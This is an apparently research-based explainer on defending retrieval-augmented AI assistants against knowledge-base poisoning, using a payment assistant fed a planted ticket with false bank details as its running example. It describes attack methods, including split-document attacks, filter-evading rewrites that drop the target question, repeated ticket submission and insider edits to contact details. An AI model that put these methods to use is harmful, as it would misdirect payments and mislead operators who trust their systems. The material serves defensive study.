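Zhang and colleagues tested HODOR, their own defence, which is similar to RobustRAG; they did not test RobustRAG itself. In HODOR, the model answers from each document separately and the system takes a majority vote. This consistently reduced the attack's success, because no single answer could draw on both documents. It also prevented the model from combining legitimate documents, and accuracy fell markedly on HotpotQA, where questions require evidence from several passages.

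### The cost in accuracy and model calls

The payment assistant would face the same difficulty if one document said that a supplier's parent company collects its payments and another gave the parent's account number. Neither document answers the question alone. Larger groups help. With three passages per group, Xiang and colleagues eliminated a seven-point loss of accuracy on open-ended news questions. But ten passages then make only four groups, and one poisoned passage can spoil a whole group. Both halves of a split attack could also land in the same group. Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking complex questions into simpler ones, but leave this to future work.

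Estimates of how much accuracy keyword aggregation loses on ordinary questions vary. Xiang and colleagues report almost no loss. With Mistral-7B on open-ended news questions, keyword aggregation answered 71% correctly and the undefended system 69%. Choudhary and colleagues tested the same combination and got 56% with keyword aggregation and 72% without a defence. It is unclear why the results differ so much, and Choudhary and colleagues were promoting a rival defence.

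The researchers' own AV Filter lost 6 to 8 points in that test. However, with GPT-4o, the strongest model they tried, keyword aggregation lost less than the AV Filter on all three datasets. On open-ended news questions, the undefended system scored 70%, keyword aggregation 64% and the AV Filter 62% to 63%. The filter had to use attention weights from Mistral-7B because GPT-4o's are not available, which may have made it less accurate.

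For ten passages, keyword aggregation makes ten short model calls and one more to write the final answer. Each short call processes only one passage, so the extra computation is smaller than the number of calls suggests. On a single graphics processor, Xiang and colleagues found that keyword aggregation took 1.6 to 3.7 times as long as the undefended system, and decoding aggregation took 1.2 to 2.9 times as long. ReliabilityRAG needs ten separate answers, 45 pairwise comparisons and a final answer. It also searches up to 1,024 combinations of passages, which is a trivial number, but with 20 passages there are about a million. The AV Filter doesn't need a separate answer from each passage, but it recalculates the attention weights each time it removes one.

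## Checking the citations in an answer

Many RAG systems cite a document for each sentence of an answer, so the payment assistant might give a supplier's account number with a link to the ticket that announced it. A basic citation check tests whether the cited document exists and supports the sentence. A more thorough check also tests whether the model relied on that document and whether the document is trustworthy. The table shows the results of all four tests on a planted ticket that announces false bank details.

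| Question | Usual test | Result for the planted ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited document exist? | Look up its identifier or web address | Pass: the ticket is in the knowledge base |
| Does it support the sentence? | Have a person or a model compare the two | Pass: the ticket gives the same account number |
| Did the model rely on it? | Remove it and ask again | Pass: without the ticket, the assistant gives the old account |
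| Is it reliable? | Rate the source, or confirm the claim elsewhere | Fail, if the operator rates tickets as unverified |

The ticket passes the tests of existence, support and reliance because the attack works only when all three hold. If the retriever had not returned the ticket, or the model had not taken the number from it, the clerk would not have seen the attacker's account.

### Whether the source exists

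Language models sometimes invent sources. A company's own system can easily catch this by giving each retrieved passage an identifier and rejecting any citation whose identifier isn't in the retrieved set.

Web links are harder to check, since a dead link may once have worked. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links that ten commercial systems cited and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links were dead. Between 3% and 13% of all the links were dead and had no archived copy, so those pages probably never existed, although the archive may have missed some real ones.

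The researchers also gave three commercial models a link-checking tool and let them correct their own citations. The share of dead links fell from between 5% and 16% to under 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged.

### Whether the source supports the sentence

Two measures of support come from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*:

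citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ statements that need a source

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Their rules require a source for every statement about the outside world, even an obvious one. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision only if the statement's citations together support the whole statement and no single citation does.

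Suppose the payment assistant gives a clerk these four statements:

| Statement | Citations | Which of them support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changed banks in March | Planted ticket, old invoice | Ticket |
| Its account number ends in 4471 | Planted ticket, old invoice | Ticket |
| Payment is due within 30 days | Contract | Contract |
| Large payments need two signatures | None | None |

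Recall is 75% (three of four statements) and precision is 60% (three of five citations). Removing both citations to the old invoice would raise precision to 100%. But that invoice still lists the old account, so the citations to it may be the only warning the clerk gets.

A citation can also support a false statement. Liu and colleagues' annotators judged whether a reader would accept a sentence of the form "According to this source, ...". The sentence "According to the ticket, the account number ends in 4471" passes that test even though the account belongs to the attacker. An answer can therefore have perfect recall and precision even if every statement in it is false.

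In 2023, the annotators found an average recall of 51.5% and precision of 74.5% for four commercial search assistants. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested 14 newer models on long research reports. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. Support also fell as the models searched more. With GPT-5.4, it dropped from 79% when the model was allowed two tool calls to 17% when it was allowed 150. The payment assistant answers from a handful of passages, so it is closer to the two-call setting.

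A language model made those judgements, and the researchers calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of them. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), a team that includes some of the same researchers, later tested eight such judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* The judges' F1 scores for identifying citations that factually support their claims ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. (F1 combines precision and recall into one figure between 0 and 1.) The judges rejected about 86% of the subtlest falsified claims and nearly all of the crudest. They also rejected 18% to 47% of the good citations, so Onweller and colleagues' support rates may be too low.

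Entailment models, which are trained to decide whether one text implies another, are a cheaper option, but their accuracy varies greatly between datasets. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.90 for one entailment model on short claims and 0.53, close to guessing, on a set of long answers. The same model scored 0.80 on a different set of long answers, where it was the best they tested. A language-model judge had no such large drops, but it cost about 100 times as much and was not always the most accurate. Operators would have to test any checker on their own documents.

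Even a perfect checker would pass an answer that cites the planted ticket. Leung and colleagues falsified claims and swapped links but never altered the source pages, so their detection rates do not apply to poisoned documents. A strict judge might even favour the planted ticket over a genuine contract, because a ticket written to answer the question puts the supplier's name and account number in one sentence, whereas the contract may give them on separate pages.

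The split attack in *InceptionRAG* may be an exception, because neither of its two documents states the false answer. A checker that tests each citation separately might reject both, but one that lets citations jointly support a statement, as Liu and colleagues do, might accept them.

### Whether the model relied on the source

A model can write an answer from memory and then cite any passage that seems to fit. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They define a citation as faithful if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

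An operator can directly test whether a cited passage affected the answer by removing or altering the passage and asking again. A changed answer shows that it did. If the answer stays the same, the model may have used its memory or another passage with the same information. With five planted tickets that give the same number, removing one would probably not change the answer, so the operator would have to remove every passage that gives that number.

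Most published tests are indirect. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words of a model's answer into a passage the model had not cited, left the original source in place and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

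The model they tested, Qwen2.5-7B, moved its citation in this way for 14% to 15% of claims on two question sets based on Wikipedia, 9% on a third and 3% on a set based on web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers were no better overall. In the earlier test by Wallat and colleagues, a larger model cited the altered passage in up to 57% of cases, but that test counted only answers in which the copied phrase reappeared, so the rates are not comparable. Both experiments show that matching words can attract a citation, but they do not show where the answer came from.

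The model has no memory of a private account number, so it must take the number from a passage. It could still cite the wrong passage, for example by copying the number from the ticket and citing the contract. That would be worse for the clerk than an accurate citation to the ticket, but a support check should catch it because the contract contains a different number.

### Whether the source is reliable

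The simplest way to test reliability is for the operator to rate each source in advance. The supplier master file might get the highest rating and tickets the lowest. The software can then show the rating beside each citation.

Like the source labels described earlier, ratings fail when an insider edits a trusted document, and a supplier's genuine notice gets a low rating if it arrives as a ticket. Confirming the number elsewhere avoids both problems but takes more work.

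The usual citation measures do not assess whether a source is reliable. The framework that Onweller and colleagues use scores links, relevance and support, so an answer that accurately reported a poisoned page would get full marks. Xu and colleagues argue that detecting injected instructions and training the model are not enough to prevent poisoning, and that a secure system also needs to check where documents come from before admitting them.

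### How citations affect readers

A citation to a poisoned document may make the reader more confident in a false answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put their own questions to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers came with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant web links or random links from other people's questions.

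People trusted answers more when they included citations. The researchers report that this held even when the links were random, although relevant links increased trust more. Five citations did not increase trust more than one. Participants checked citations on just under 10% of the answers that had them, and "checking" meant only hovering over a citation to see the web address. Those who checked more often gave lower ratings, perhaps because they were already suspicious.

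The experiment did not include correct citations to false documents. A careful reader who opens a random link may notice that something is wrong, but a clerk who opens the planted ticket finds the same number that the assistant gave, so checking may well reassure them. Finance staff handling real money might check more often than paid volunteers, but checking helps only if they ask who wrote the ticket.

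Citations still give the clerk more to judge than the account number alone. If an answer cites only one ticket from an unverified sender, the clerk can see how little evidence there is for the new account, particularly if the screen shows the document's type and date. Support checks also catch the assistant's own mistakes, such as swapping two digits in a genuine account number, which may be far more common than attacks. After a bad payment, investigators can start from the cited document.

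### When a second source helps

A cautious clerk might look for a second document with the same account number. How much that helps depends on how likely the second source would be to agree if the first were false:

odds after checking = odds before × P(second source agrees, if the notice is genuine) ÷ P(second source agrees, if it is fraudulent)

In the earlier example, 490 of the 500 notices of new bank details were genuine, so the odds that a notice was genuine were 49 to 1. Suppose the clerk phones suppliers on numbers the company already holds, and they confirm 95% of genuine notices and 1% of fraudulent ones (invented rates). A confirmation then multiplies the odds by 95, to 4,655 to 1. If the second source is another ticket, and fraudsters send follow-up tickets as often as real suppliers do, the odds stay at 49 to 1. If fraudsters send them more often than suppliers do, the odds fall.

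Two sources are independent here if whatever made one false would not affect the other. Different file names, authors or websites do not guarantee this, because one attacker can file several tickets under different names or publish the same claim on several sites. An attacker can also claim in a single document that several authorities agree, as Lu and colleagues did with the invented endorsements in ToxicRAG, but all of those endorsements come from the same writer.

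Honest people can also make sources less independent. An employee who believes the ticket may copy the new account number into the wiki, and the assistant may save it to its memory. The clerk then finds three records that agree, two of them from trusted sources, but all three originate with the attacker. Even a supplier master file with its own editors does not count as a second source if those editors update it from tickets.

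### What an agent can verify for itself

Instead of checking citations afterwards, an operator can instruct the model to question claims before using them. Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested this in *Poisoned Playbooks* on AI security agents, which consult public write-ups while looking for weaknesses in software. The researchers planted write-ups containing false technical claims and recorded whether the agent's strategy depended on those claims. They used 11 practice challenges and 11 real vulnerabilities, mainly with Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, and repeated some tests with GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

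They sorted the false claims by the evidence available to the agent:

| Evidence against the claim | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| In the material at hand, such as source code | Rejected nearly all of the claims |
| In the model's own knowledge | Varied: newer models rejected some that older ones accepted |
| In neither, as with the behaviour of an outside component while it runs | Accepted nearly all of the claims |

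With the real vulnerabilities, Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about three well-documented cases but accepted seven of the eight false claims about vulnerabilities disclosed after its training data ended. The eighth was about the database Redis, and Opus 4.6 had enough information to reject it, although an earlier model had accepted it.

This pattern is plausible but partly circular, because Park and colleagues categorised the real vulnerabilities partly by whether the agent accepted the claim. The agents also had ways to find out more, such as checking the exact version of a component or running a test, but none tried.

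Verification prompting means telling the agent to separate claims it can confirm with the available evidence from those it cannot. Park and colleagues tested it on five false claims about the behaviour of outside components. The agent accepted all five without the prompt but almost none with it, instead marking the claims as unverified and returning to a strategy based on the source code. The change is large, but the test covered only five claims, all false, so we don't know how often the prompt would also make an agent disregard a true one. The available code contradicted one of the five claims, and the agent had already rejected that claim in a separate end-to-end test.

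The prompt also adds no evidence, and it worked here because the agent had source code to fall back on. Retrieving several write-ups helped when one of them was correct, but not when the poisoned write-up was the only one on the subject. Park and colleagues point out that an attacker could publish several consistent write-ups, or make an uncheckable claim look as though the code supports it, but they did not test either attack.

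A supplier's new account number belongs in the table's last category, because neither the model's knowledge nor the older documents can show whether the supplier has changed banks. With a verification prompt, the assistant might warn the clerk that the number comes from a single unconfirmed ticket. But it would have to give the same warning about a genuine change, and if the clerk then used the account number in the contract, the money would go to a closed account. When a decision depends mainly on a claim that the agent cannot verify, Park and colleagues recommend seeking more evidence or referring the decision to a person, which here means that the clerk phones the supplier.

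## Limiting who can write and what a poisoned answer can do

Phoning the supplier protects the company even if nobody suspects the ticket. An operator can get the same advantage by restricting who can change important facts, limiting what the assistant can do with a false one, and preparing to undo the damage. Researchers have paid little attention to restricting who can change facts. Of the four papers that Xu and colleagues list as mainly defending the integrity and origin of the knowledge base, two only trace poison after an attack. Another 19 deal with access control and privacy, but their aim is to stop people from reading or inferring protected documents, not from writing false ones.

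### Fewer writers for the facts that matter

Suppose 900 suppliers can file tickets, 400 employees can edit the wiki and three people in purchasing can edit the supplier register. If the payment assistant looks for account numbers in all three collections, 1,303 people can try to change its answer. Limiting it to account numbers from the register reduces that number to three.

The search software has to enforce this separation, because a model instructed to prefer the register may do so on most questions but not on one. With separate collections, a question about bank details never retrieves a ticket, but other questions still might. A clerk who asks for a summary of a supplier's recent messages needs the tickets, and the summary may repeat the false account number. The software can catch this by checking finished answers and removing any account number that the register doesn't list for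 that supplier, but then a genuine change of bank has no effect until someone in purchasing enters it in the register.

The operator can also require two people for each change to the register, one to enter the new number and another to approve it. A thief with one stolen account then cannot complete the change. The approval must apply to the exact entry, so that any later edit cancels it. The approver must also check the entry against something other than the ticket, because an entry copied from a fraudulent ticket will match it. Phoning the supplier is practical for a register that changes a few times a day. Such a check would be impractical for every edit to a wiki, and people who approve hundreds of changes a week are likely to stop reading them.

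### What a signature proves

To sign a document, the author's software computes a hash of the text and uses a private key to turn that hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the document has changed. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed this exact text, but not that the text is true or that the key's owner signed it.

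| What happens | Does a signature check stop it? |
|---|---|
| An outsider without a key submits a forged contract | Yes |
| Someone without a key alters a signed contract in storage | Yes |
| An employee signs a contract containing a false account number | No |
| A thief signs with a colleague's key | No |
| Someone uploads an old signed contract that lists a closed account | Only if the system also checks which version is current |

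Patil states part of this as a proposition. If a defence checks signatures but not content, an insider with a valid signing key has the same attack success rate as with no defence. Signatures still help against attackers who have no key. The last row of the table resembles another attack on Patil's list, in which someone adds correct figures from an earlier tax year so that the system presents them as current.

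An operator can also weaken signatures by applying them too late. If the ingestion software signs every document on arrival, the planted ticket also gets a valid signature, which proves only that the ticket came in by the usual route.

### The attacker that "provably secure" leaves out

Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025) make a much stronger claim in *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their system, SAG, gives each user a private store of encrypted documents and embeddings, which only someone who authenticates as that user can decrypt. An administrator runs a separate public store, in which every entry carries a checksum computed with a secret key. If an entry no longer matches its checksum, the system rejects it and triggers a rollback. When a user asks a question, the system searches the public store and that user's private store together.

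Zhou and colleagues tested eight poisoning attacks, including PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG, on collections of emails, medical dialogues, legislation and financial news. They reported a success rate of 0.00 in every test. That is plausible for the attacker in their security proof, who can reach only stored data while trusted hardware protects the keys. Without the system key, this attacker cannot create a public entry that passes the check.

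The proof does not cover people who are allowed to write. If the administrator adds a fraudulent notice to the public store, the system gives it a valid checksum. If a user uploads the notice to a private store, the system encrypts it like any other document, although the notice can mislead only that user. This isolation is valuable for personal files, but a clerk uses the payment assistant to find out what suppliers and colleagues have written. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that SAG may work less well in recommendation systems that put users' uploads into a shared index.

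There are also problems within the limits of the proof. For private documents, the published integrity check compares a hash of the decryption key, so it detects a wrong key but not an altered document. Altered ciphertext might therefore pass the check, although the decrypted text could be partly garbled. A checksum over the document, as in the public store, would fix this. The reported results are also ambiguous. Zhou and colleagues define recall as the share of poisoned samples that the defence detects, but they report a recall of zero as a success, apparently meaning that the system retrieved no poisoned samples.

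Xu and colleagues classify SAG as a confidentiality defence, which matches its proven guarantees. SAG took 2.3 seconds to process ten 512-character chunks with the simpler of its two encryption schemes and 6.4 seconds with the other.

### Letting new documents in on probation

Checks before storage delay every new document. A knowledge base that takes in news or service alerts may need them within seconds, so some operators might prefer to make documents searchable first and check them afterwards. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, propose a way to limit the risk:

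1. The system runs quick checks on a new document, gives it a deadline and makes it searchable as "provisional".
2. A verifier examines the document in the background. It must approve both the source and the content, because a trusted source may itself be compromised.
3. If the verifier records its approval before the deadline, the document becomes "trusted" and stays searchable.
4. Otherwise, a separate scheduler hides the document at the deadline. The scheduler doesn't wait for the verifier, so it still works when the verifier has a backlog.
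5. If approval comes later, the hidden document becomes trusted. No document gets a second provisional period.

The scheme therefore holds back only documents that have missed their deadline. It gives this bound:

time that an unchecked document is searchable ≤ T + δ

T is the deadline, counted from when the document becomes searchable, and δ is the time the system takes to stop returning the document after the deadline. In one test on the vector database Milvus, δ reached about 0.43 seconds at the 95th percentile. With a one-second deadline, that lengthens the maximum exposure by over 40%. The search index did the filtering in this test, and a separate record of each document's status can take effect faster.

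The bound holds however bad the verifier is, provided that the attacker cannot change the deadlines or the status records. But it limits exposure to unchecked documents, not to all poisoned ones. If the verifier approves a poisoned document, the document stays searchable until someone discovers the poisoning.

Xu and colleagues first tested the scheme with a simulated verifier that made no mistakes but had a backlog. They used 600 newsgroup posts and a one-second deadline, and counted how often searches returned poison.

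| Policy | Poisoned retrievals (median) |
|---|---|
| No checks | 49 |
| Search first, check later, no deadline | 34 |
| Search first, check later, one-second deadline | 7 |
| Check before making searchable | 0 |

When the verifier kept up, it finished checking before the deadline, so the deadline made no difference. When checks were backlogged, lengthening the deadline to two seconds raised the count from 7 to 14.

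Clean documents became searchable within 3 milliseconds, compared with 6.3 seconds when the system checked them first. When there was a backlog, however, all six new clean documents in each run missed the deadline and disappeared from search. Five of the six came back, typically after about 5 seconds, and one was still hidden when the test ended. A user could therefore find a document, ask about it again a moment later and get no result.

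The results were worse with a real detector. It added two standardised scores, one for how similar a passage's two halves were and one for the passage's distance from its ten nearest neighbours in the collection, and compared the total with a threshold. The researchers had chosen the threshold using poison made with one recipe. The detector caught 125 of 128 poisoned items made with that recipe, but only 4 of 64 made with a variant that added natural-looking text. It also refused 65 of 320 clean items, a false-positive rate of 20%. In a replay of 300 arrivals, it approved 38 poisoned items, so checking before publication didn't keep them out, and all 38 were still searchable at the end.

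For bank details, a deadline of seconds is unrealistic because the check is a phone call. If purchasing needs a day to make it, a fraudulent notice could misdirect a payment at any time during that day. An attacker could also submit a new ticket each time the last one expired, since the time limit applies to each document separately. Checking first is the better policy because a genuine supplier can usually wait a day for the company to record a new account.

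### Keeping an answer from becoming an action

A read-only assistant can search and answer but has no tools for making payments, sending messages or editing records. A poisoned ticket cannot make it do any of those things, whatever text it leads the model to write. The assistant should also be unable to save notes for later conversations, since that is a form of writing. The simplest fraud is still possible, in which the assistant displays a false number and the clerk makes the payment.

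A confirmation step in the payment system can guard against that if it adds new information. A "Pay this account?" button in the chat window only repeats the number the clerk has just read. A stronger system compares the account on the payment order with the supplier register and, if they differ, holds the order until a second employee has phoned the supplier. The same principle applies to other acts that are hard to reverse, such as deleting records or sending confidential files. The employee who confirms the act should see the recipient and contents taken from the pending action, not from the assistant's description of it.

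Operators often exempt small amounts to save time. If payments under £1,000 need no confirmation, an attacker who diverts 20 payments of £900 before anyone notices takes £18,000. A cumulative limit of £1,000 on payments to each new account would stop this at the second payment, which would need a phone call.

Isolation designs go further by keeping retrieved text away from the model that plans actions or writes the final answer. In one design, a reader model with no tools extracts specified items from the retrieved passages and enters them in a form with fixed fields, such as supplier, account number and document identifier. Ordinary software checks that the account field contains only a valid number. A second model receives the completed form but not the passages, so a command hidden in a passage cannot reach it directly. The command might still mislead the reader model, but that model can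 only fill in the form incorrectly.

Like boundary marking, isolation protects mainly against injected instructions. The form passes a false account number to the second model just as it would a real one, and a free-text "notes" field could let commands through too. Isolation also limits what the assistant can do. A form works for an account number, but a clerk who wants a contract clause explained needs an answer based on its wording.

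For the most sensitive fields, the operator can withhold the value from both models. The answering model writes a placeholder for the supplier's account number, and software fills in the number from the register. This prevents tickets from changing the digits and models from miscopying them, but the answer will still be wrong if the register is wrong.

### Tracing a false answer

After a misdirected payment, investigators need to know which documents produced the false answer. The simplest way to prepare is to log each question, the answer, and the identifier and version of every passage the model received, so that investigators don't have to reconstruct what happened.

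*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, which starts from a user's report of a question and a wrong answer. It retrieves the top passages for that question and asks a language model whether each one encourages the reported answer. It sets aside those that do, retrieves replacements and repeats the check until it has found enough passages that don't.

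RAGOrigin, by Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, comes from largely the same team. It ranks the stored texts by similarity to the question and feeds them to the model in successive groups, stopping when enough groups fail to reproduce the wrong answer. It then scores each text it has covered on three measures:

- the similarity between the text's embedding and the question's
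- how probable a language model finds the question after reading the text
- how probable the model finds the wrong answer after reading the text and the question

The system standardises the three measures, averages them and splits the texts into two clusters. It labels the cluster with the higher average score as poisoned.

The table includes a simpler method, in which the answering model explains which passages it used. All the tests used five poisoned texts per question.

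| Method and source | Attacks | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own explanation (*Traceback*) | PoisonedRAG | 0–2.6% | 17–33% |
| RAGForensics (*Traceback*) | PoisonedRAG, injected instructions | 0.4–2.7% | 0–3.2% |
| RAGForensics (*Who Taught the Lie?*) | Four attacks that make the system refuse to answer | 0–4% | 54–87% |
| RAGOrigin (*Who Taught the Lie?*) | All nine attacks in the main test | Up to 3% | Under 1% |

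The first row suggests that investigators shouldn't rely on an answer's citations alone, since the model didn't cite between a sixth and a third of the poison. RAGForensics does badly in the third row because a text that provokes a refusal need not resemble the refusal. It did better against attackers who knew how it worked and disguised their texts as support for the correct answer, with misses of at most 4.7%. It did much worse in the *InceptionRAG* tests, where the attack split a false answer between two documents.

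Both methods look for documents that support the reported answer, whether or not it is true. The RAGForensics prompt instructs the model to ignore whether the answer is correct. If an attacker reported the supplier's real account number as an error, the system could identify the genuine contract as poison. The researchers assume that users report honestly, but an operator who automatically deletes flagged documents gives everyone with a feedback button some control over the knowledge base. A person should confirm the true answer before the operator removes any documents.

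Honest errors cause a similar problem. RAGForensics tries to identify them by removing the suspected texts and rerunning the query. If the wrong answer persists, it rules out poisoning as the cause. But removing an outdated invoice would also change the answer, so this test cannot distinguish an old document from a malicious one. Both methods also search only the current knowledge base. If the attacker has already deleted the ticket or changed the number back, neither method can find the poisoned text, but a log and old versions would still show it.

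### Removing every copy

Investigators who find a poisoned document must decide how much else to remove with it. In the tests of provisional visibility, Xu and colleagues hid all the poison whether they revoked whole sources, batches or individual items. The collateral removal of clean content was about 83% by source, 43% by batch and zero by item. Revoking individual items looks best only because every poisoned item was identified in the test. An operator who knows that someone stole an account, but not what the thief wrote, may have to hide everything from that account and restore the legitimate documents one by one.

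Hiding a document may not take effect at once. When the search index did the filtering in Milvus Lite, a small version of the Milvus database, between 29% and 48% of searches made immediately after poisoned documents were hidden still returned them. The operator should repeat the original question to check that the document no longer appears.

Rolling the knowledge base back to an earlier snapshot is quicker than sorting through documents, but it loses every legitimate update made since then. It also fails if the poison was already there when the snapshot was taken. Restoring an old snapshot can also bring back a deleted document. Xu and colleagues, who did not test restoration, say operators must keep a record of revoked documents for as long as any old copy exists, and apply it whenever they restore or rebuild the knowledge base.

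Deleting the ticket does not delete answers that the assistant has already derived from it. Many systems cache answers to respond quickly to repeated questions, and the cache may keep giving out the false number. If each cached answer includes the identifiers of its source documents, software can delete every answer that used the ticket. Otherwise, it is safest to clear the whole cache, which takes only some time and computing.

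Saved memories are harder to clear because they may hold information that exists nowhere else. If each memory is stored with its source, and each later note with the memory it came from, software can delete only the affected ones. Investigators also have to look for copies made by people. If an employee has pasted the account number into the wiki, no automatic record connects that page to the ticket, so investigators should search every collection for the number.

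### What an insider can still do

A purchasing employee who can edit the register already has the access that these controls are meant to protect. Requiring a second approver stops that employee from acting alone, but the two could still collude. The requirement may also fail if the employee can change the supplier's phone number without approval, because the approver would then dial the "number already held" and reach an accomplice. Contact details therefore need the same protection as account numbers, and the approver should use a number that was on file well before the request.

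An insider can also alter a fact that nobody thought to protect. The operator may require two people to change bank details but only one to change payment terms, discounts or the amount above which an invoice needs a second signature. Someone who raises that amount in the finance manual could get a large false invoice paid without touching the register. Requiring two people for every such change would slow ordinary work, so one person will still be able to make some of them alone.

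An outsider with a stolen account has the same opportunities until someone notices the theft. Requiring a fresh login with a physical security key for each register change makes a stolen password insufficient, but malware on the employee's computer may alter the entry after they log in. The change will then be logged under the employee's name with a valid signature, and investigators would need evidence from the computer to establish who made it.

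## How the layers combine and fail together

Multiplying the miss rates of several of these checks gives their combined miss rate only if the checks fail independently. Checks that examine the same text often fail on the same documents, and an attacker can look for such documents on purpose, so the combined rate can be higher than the product.

### Multiplying miss rates

Suppose the payment assistant has three filters, with miss rates of 20%, 30% and 40%. If they fail independently, the share of poisoned documents that gets past all three is:

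0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024, or 2.4%

In general, the share depends on how each filter performs on the documents that got past the filters before it:

P(all miss) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₁ and M₂)

M₁ means that filter 1 misses the document, and the vertical bar means "given that". The second term may not be 30%, because the operator measured that rate on all poisoned documents, including the crude ones that filter 1 removes. The documents that survive filter 1 are probably better disguised, so filter 2 may miss far more than 30% of them.

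The table follows 1,000 poisoned tickets through the three filters. Every row is consistent with the same individual miss rates.

| How the failures relate | Left after filter 1 | Left after filter 2 | Left after filter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filters miss different tickets | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| The failures are independent | 200 | 60 | 24 |
| The filters mostly miss the same tickets | 200 | 180 | 171 |
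| Filters 2 and 3 miss everything that filter 1 misses | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The combined miss rate can therefore be anything from 0 to 20%. It cannot exceed 20% because every ticket that gets through has to pass filter 1. The individual rates don't show which row applies, so the operator has to send the same poisoned tickets through the whole stack and count how many get through.

### How an adaptive attacker changes the rates

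Even the 20% upper bound holds only for the kind of poison tested. An attacker who rewrites the tickets can raise all three miss rates at once.

Kumar and Sahaym measured miss rates on Natural Questions for RAGuard, RAGDefender and near-duplicate removal. Multiplying these rates gives 0.6% when PoisonedRAG's passages include the target question and 13% when they don't. So even if these filters failed independently, deleting the question would let through more than 20 times as much poison. The real combined rates are unknown because Kumar and Sahaym ran each filter separately.

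Poisoned documents tuned against one filter can also get past others. Kumar and Sahaym adjusted poisoned documents until their own trained filter let them through, then gave the same documents to the other filters. The miss rates ranged from 7% to 100%, and the filter with the 7% rate also blocked almost every clean passage.

An attacker can also simply try again. With a combined miss rate of 2.4%, an attacker who files 20 tickets has a 38% chance of getting at least one through, if each ticket passes or fails independently:

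1 − (1 − 0.024)²⁰ = 0.38

### The cost to legitimate documents

False positives accumulate as well. If three independent filters each block 5% of legitimate documents, together they block:

1 − 0.95³ = 0.143, or 14.3%

If three filters each block 5% of legitimate documents, together they block 5% if they all block the same documents and 15% if they never overlap. Overlap therefore means that fewer legitimate documents are lost, but also that the filters catch less poison between them. If the false-positive rate hardly rises as the operator adds filters, the stack may contain several versions of the same filter.

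The operator could instead block a ticket only when at least two of the three filters flag it. If the filters fail independently, this cuts the false-positive rate from 14.3% to 0.7% but raises the miss rate from 2.4% to 21.2%. The filter with the 20% miss rate would catch slightly more poison by itself, but it would also block more genuine tickets.

Any combination of filters that examine the same text amounts to one large filter, so the detection bound applies to the whole combination. In the earlier example of notices of new bank details, the detection rate could exceed the false-positive rate by at most 20 percentage points. A filter that blocks 5% of the genuine notices can therefore catch at most 25% of the fraudulent ones. Suppose three such filters made errors independently on both kinds of notice. Together they would catch 57.8% of the fraudulent notices and block 14.3% of the genuine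 ones, a difference of 43.5 percentage points, which is more than twice what the bound allows. The filters' errors must therefore overlap, however differently the filters were built.

### Three layers in TriShieldRAG

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, built a three-layer defence, found an easy way past it and traced the failure through each layer.

The ingestion filter scores each document for repetitive wording, suspicious patterns and distance from the centre of the knowledge base's embeddings. The pattern score rises by 0.5 if the document contains the target question word for word, by 0.4 if it is short and includes a question-like sentence, and by 0.3 if it uses stock phrases such as "verified records". The filter blocks the document if the combined score, which is roughly the highest of the three, reaches 0.5. At ingestion, the test for the target question would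 need a list of likely questions, but Mohanty and colleagues also allow the filter to run on retrieved passages, when the system knows the question.

Next, a trust ranking scores each retrieved passage and drops any that score below 0.35:

trust = 0.45 × source rating + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

The source rating is 1.0 for curated sources, 0.5 for unknown ones and 0.1 for those tagged as poisoned. Consistency is the share of the passage's words that also occur in the other retrieved passages, and relevance is the retriever's score.

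Finally, three models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) answer from the surviving passages, and the system accepts an answer that at least two of them give. If they all disagree, it discards the least trusted third of the passages, retrieves replacements and holds one more vote. It returns the result of that vote even if the models still disagree.

The tests used 100 questions from each benchmark, with five poisoned texts per question, five retrieved passages and the full collections of 2.7 million passages for Natural Questions and 5.2 million for HotpotQA. The original attack used PoisonedRAG's released texts with the target question at the front. The adaptive attacker made only two changes, leaving out the question and giving each document an ordinary title taken from its own text. These are the attack success rates, averaged over four trials on Natural Questions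 and three on HotpotQA:

| Benchmark | Defence | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 79% | 56% |
| Natural Questions | TriShieldRAG | 1% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | None | 89% | 86% |
| HotpotQA | TriShieldRAG | 10% | 85% |

The defence looks excellent against the original attack, but against the adaptive attack it gave no useful protection on HotpotQA and was slightly worse than no defence on Natural Questions.

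### One cue behind the ingestion filter

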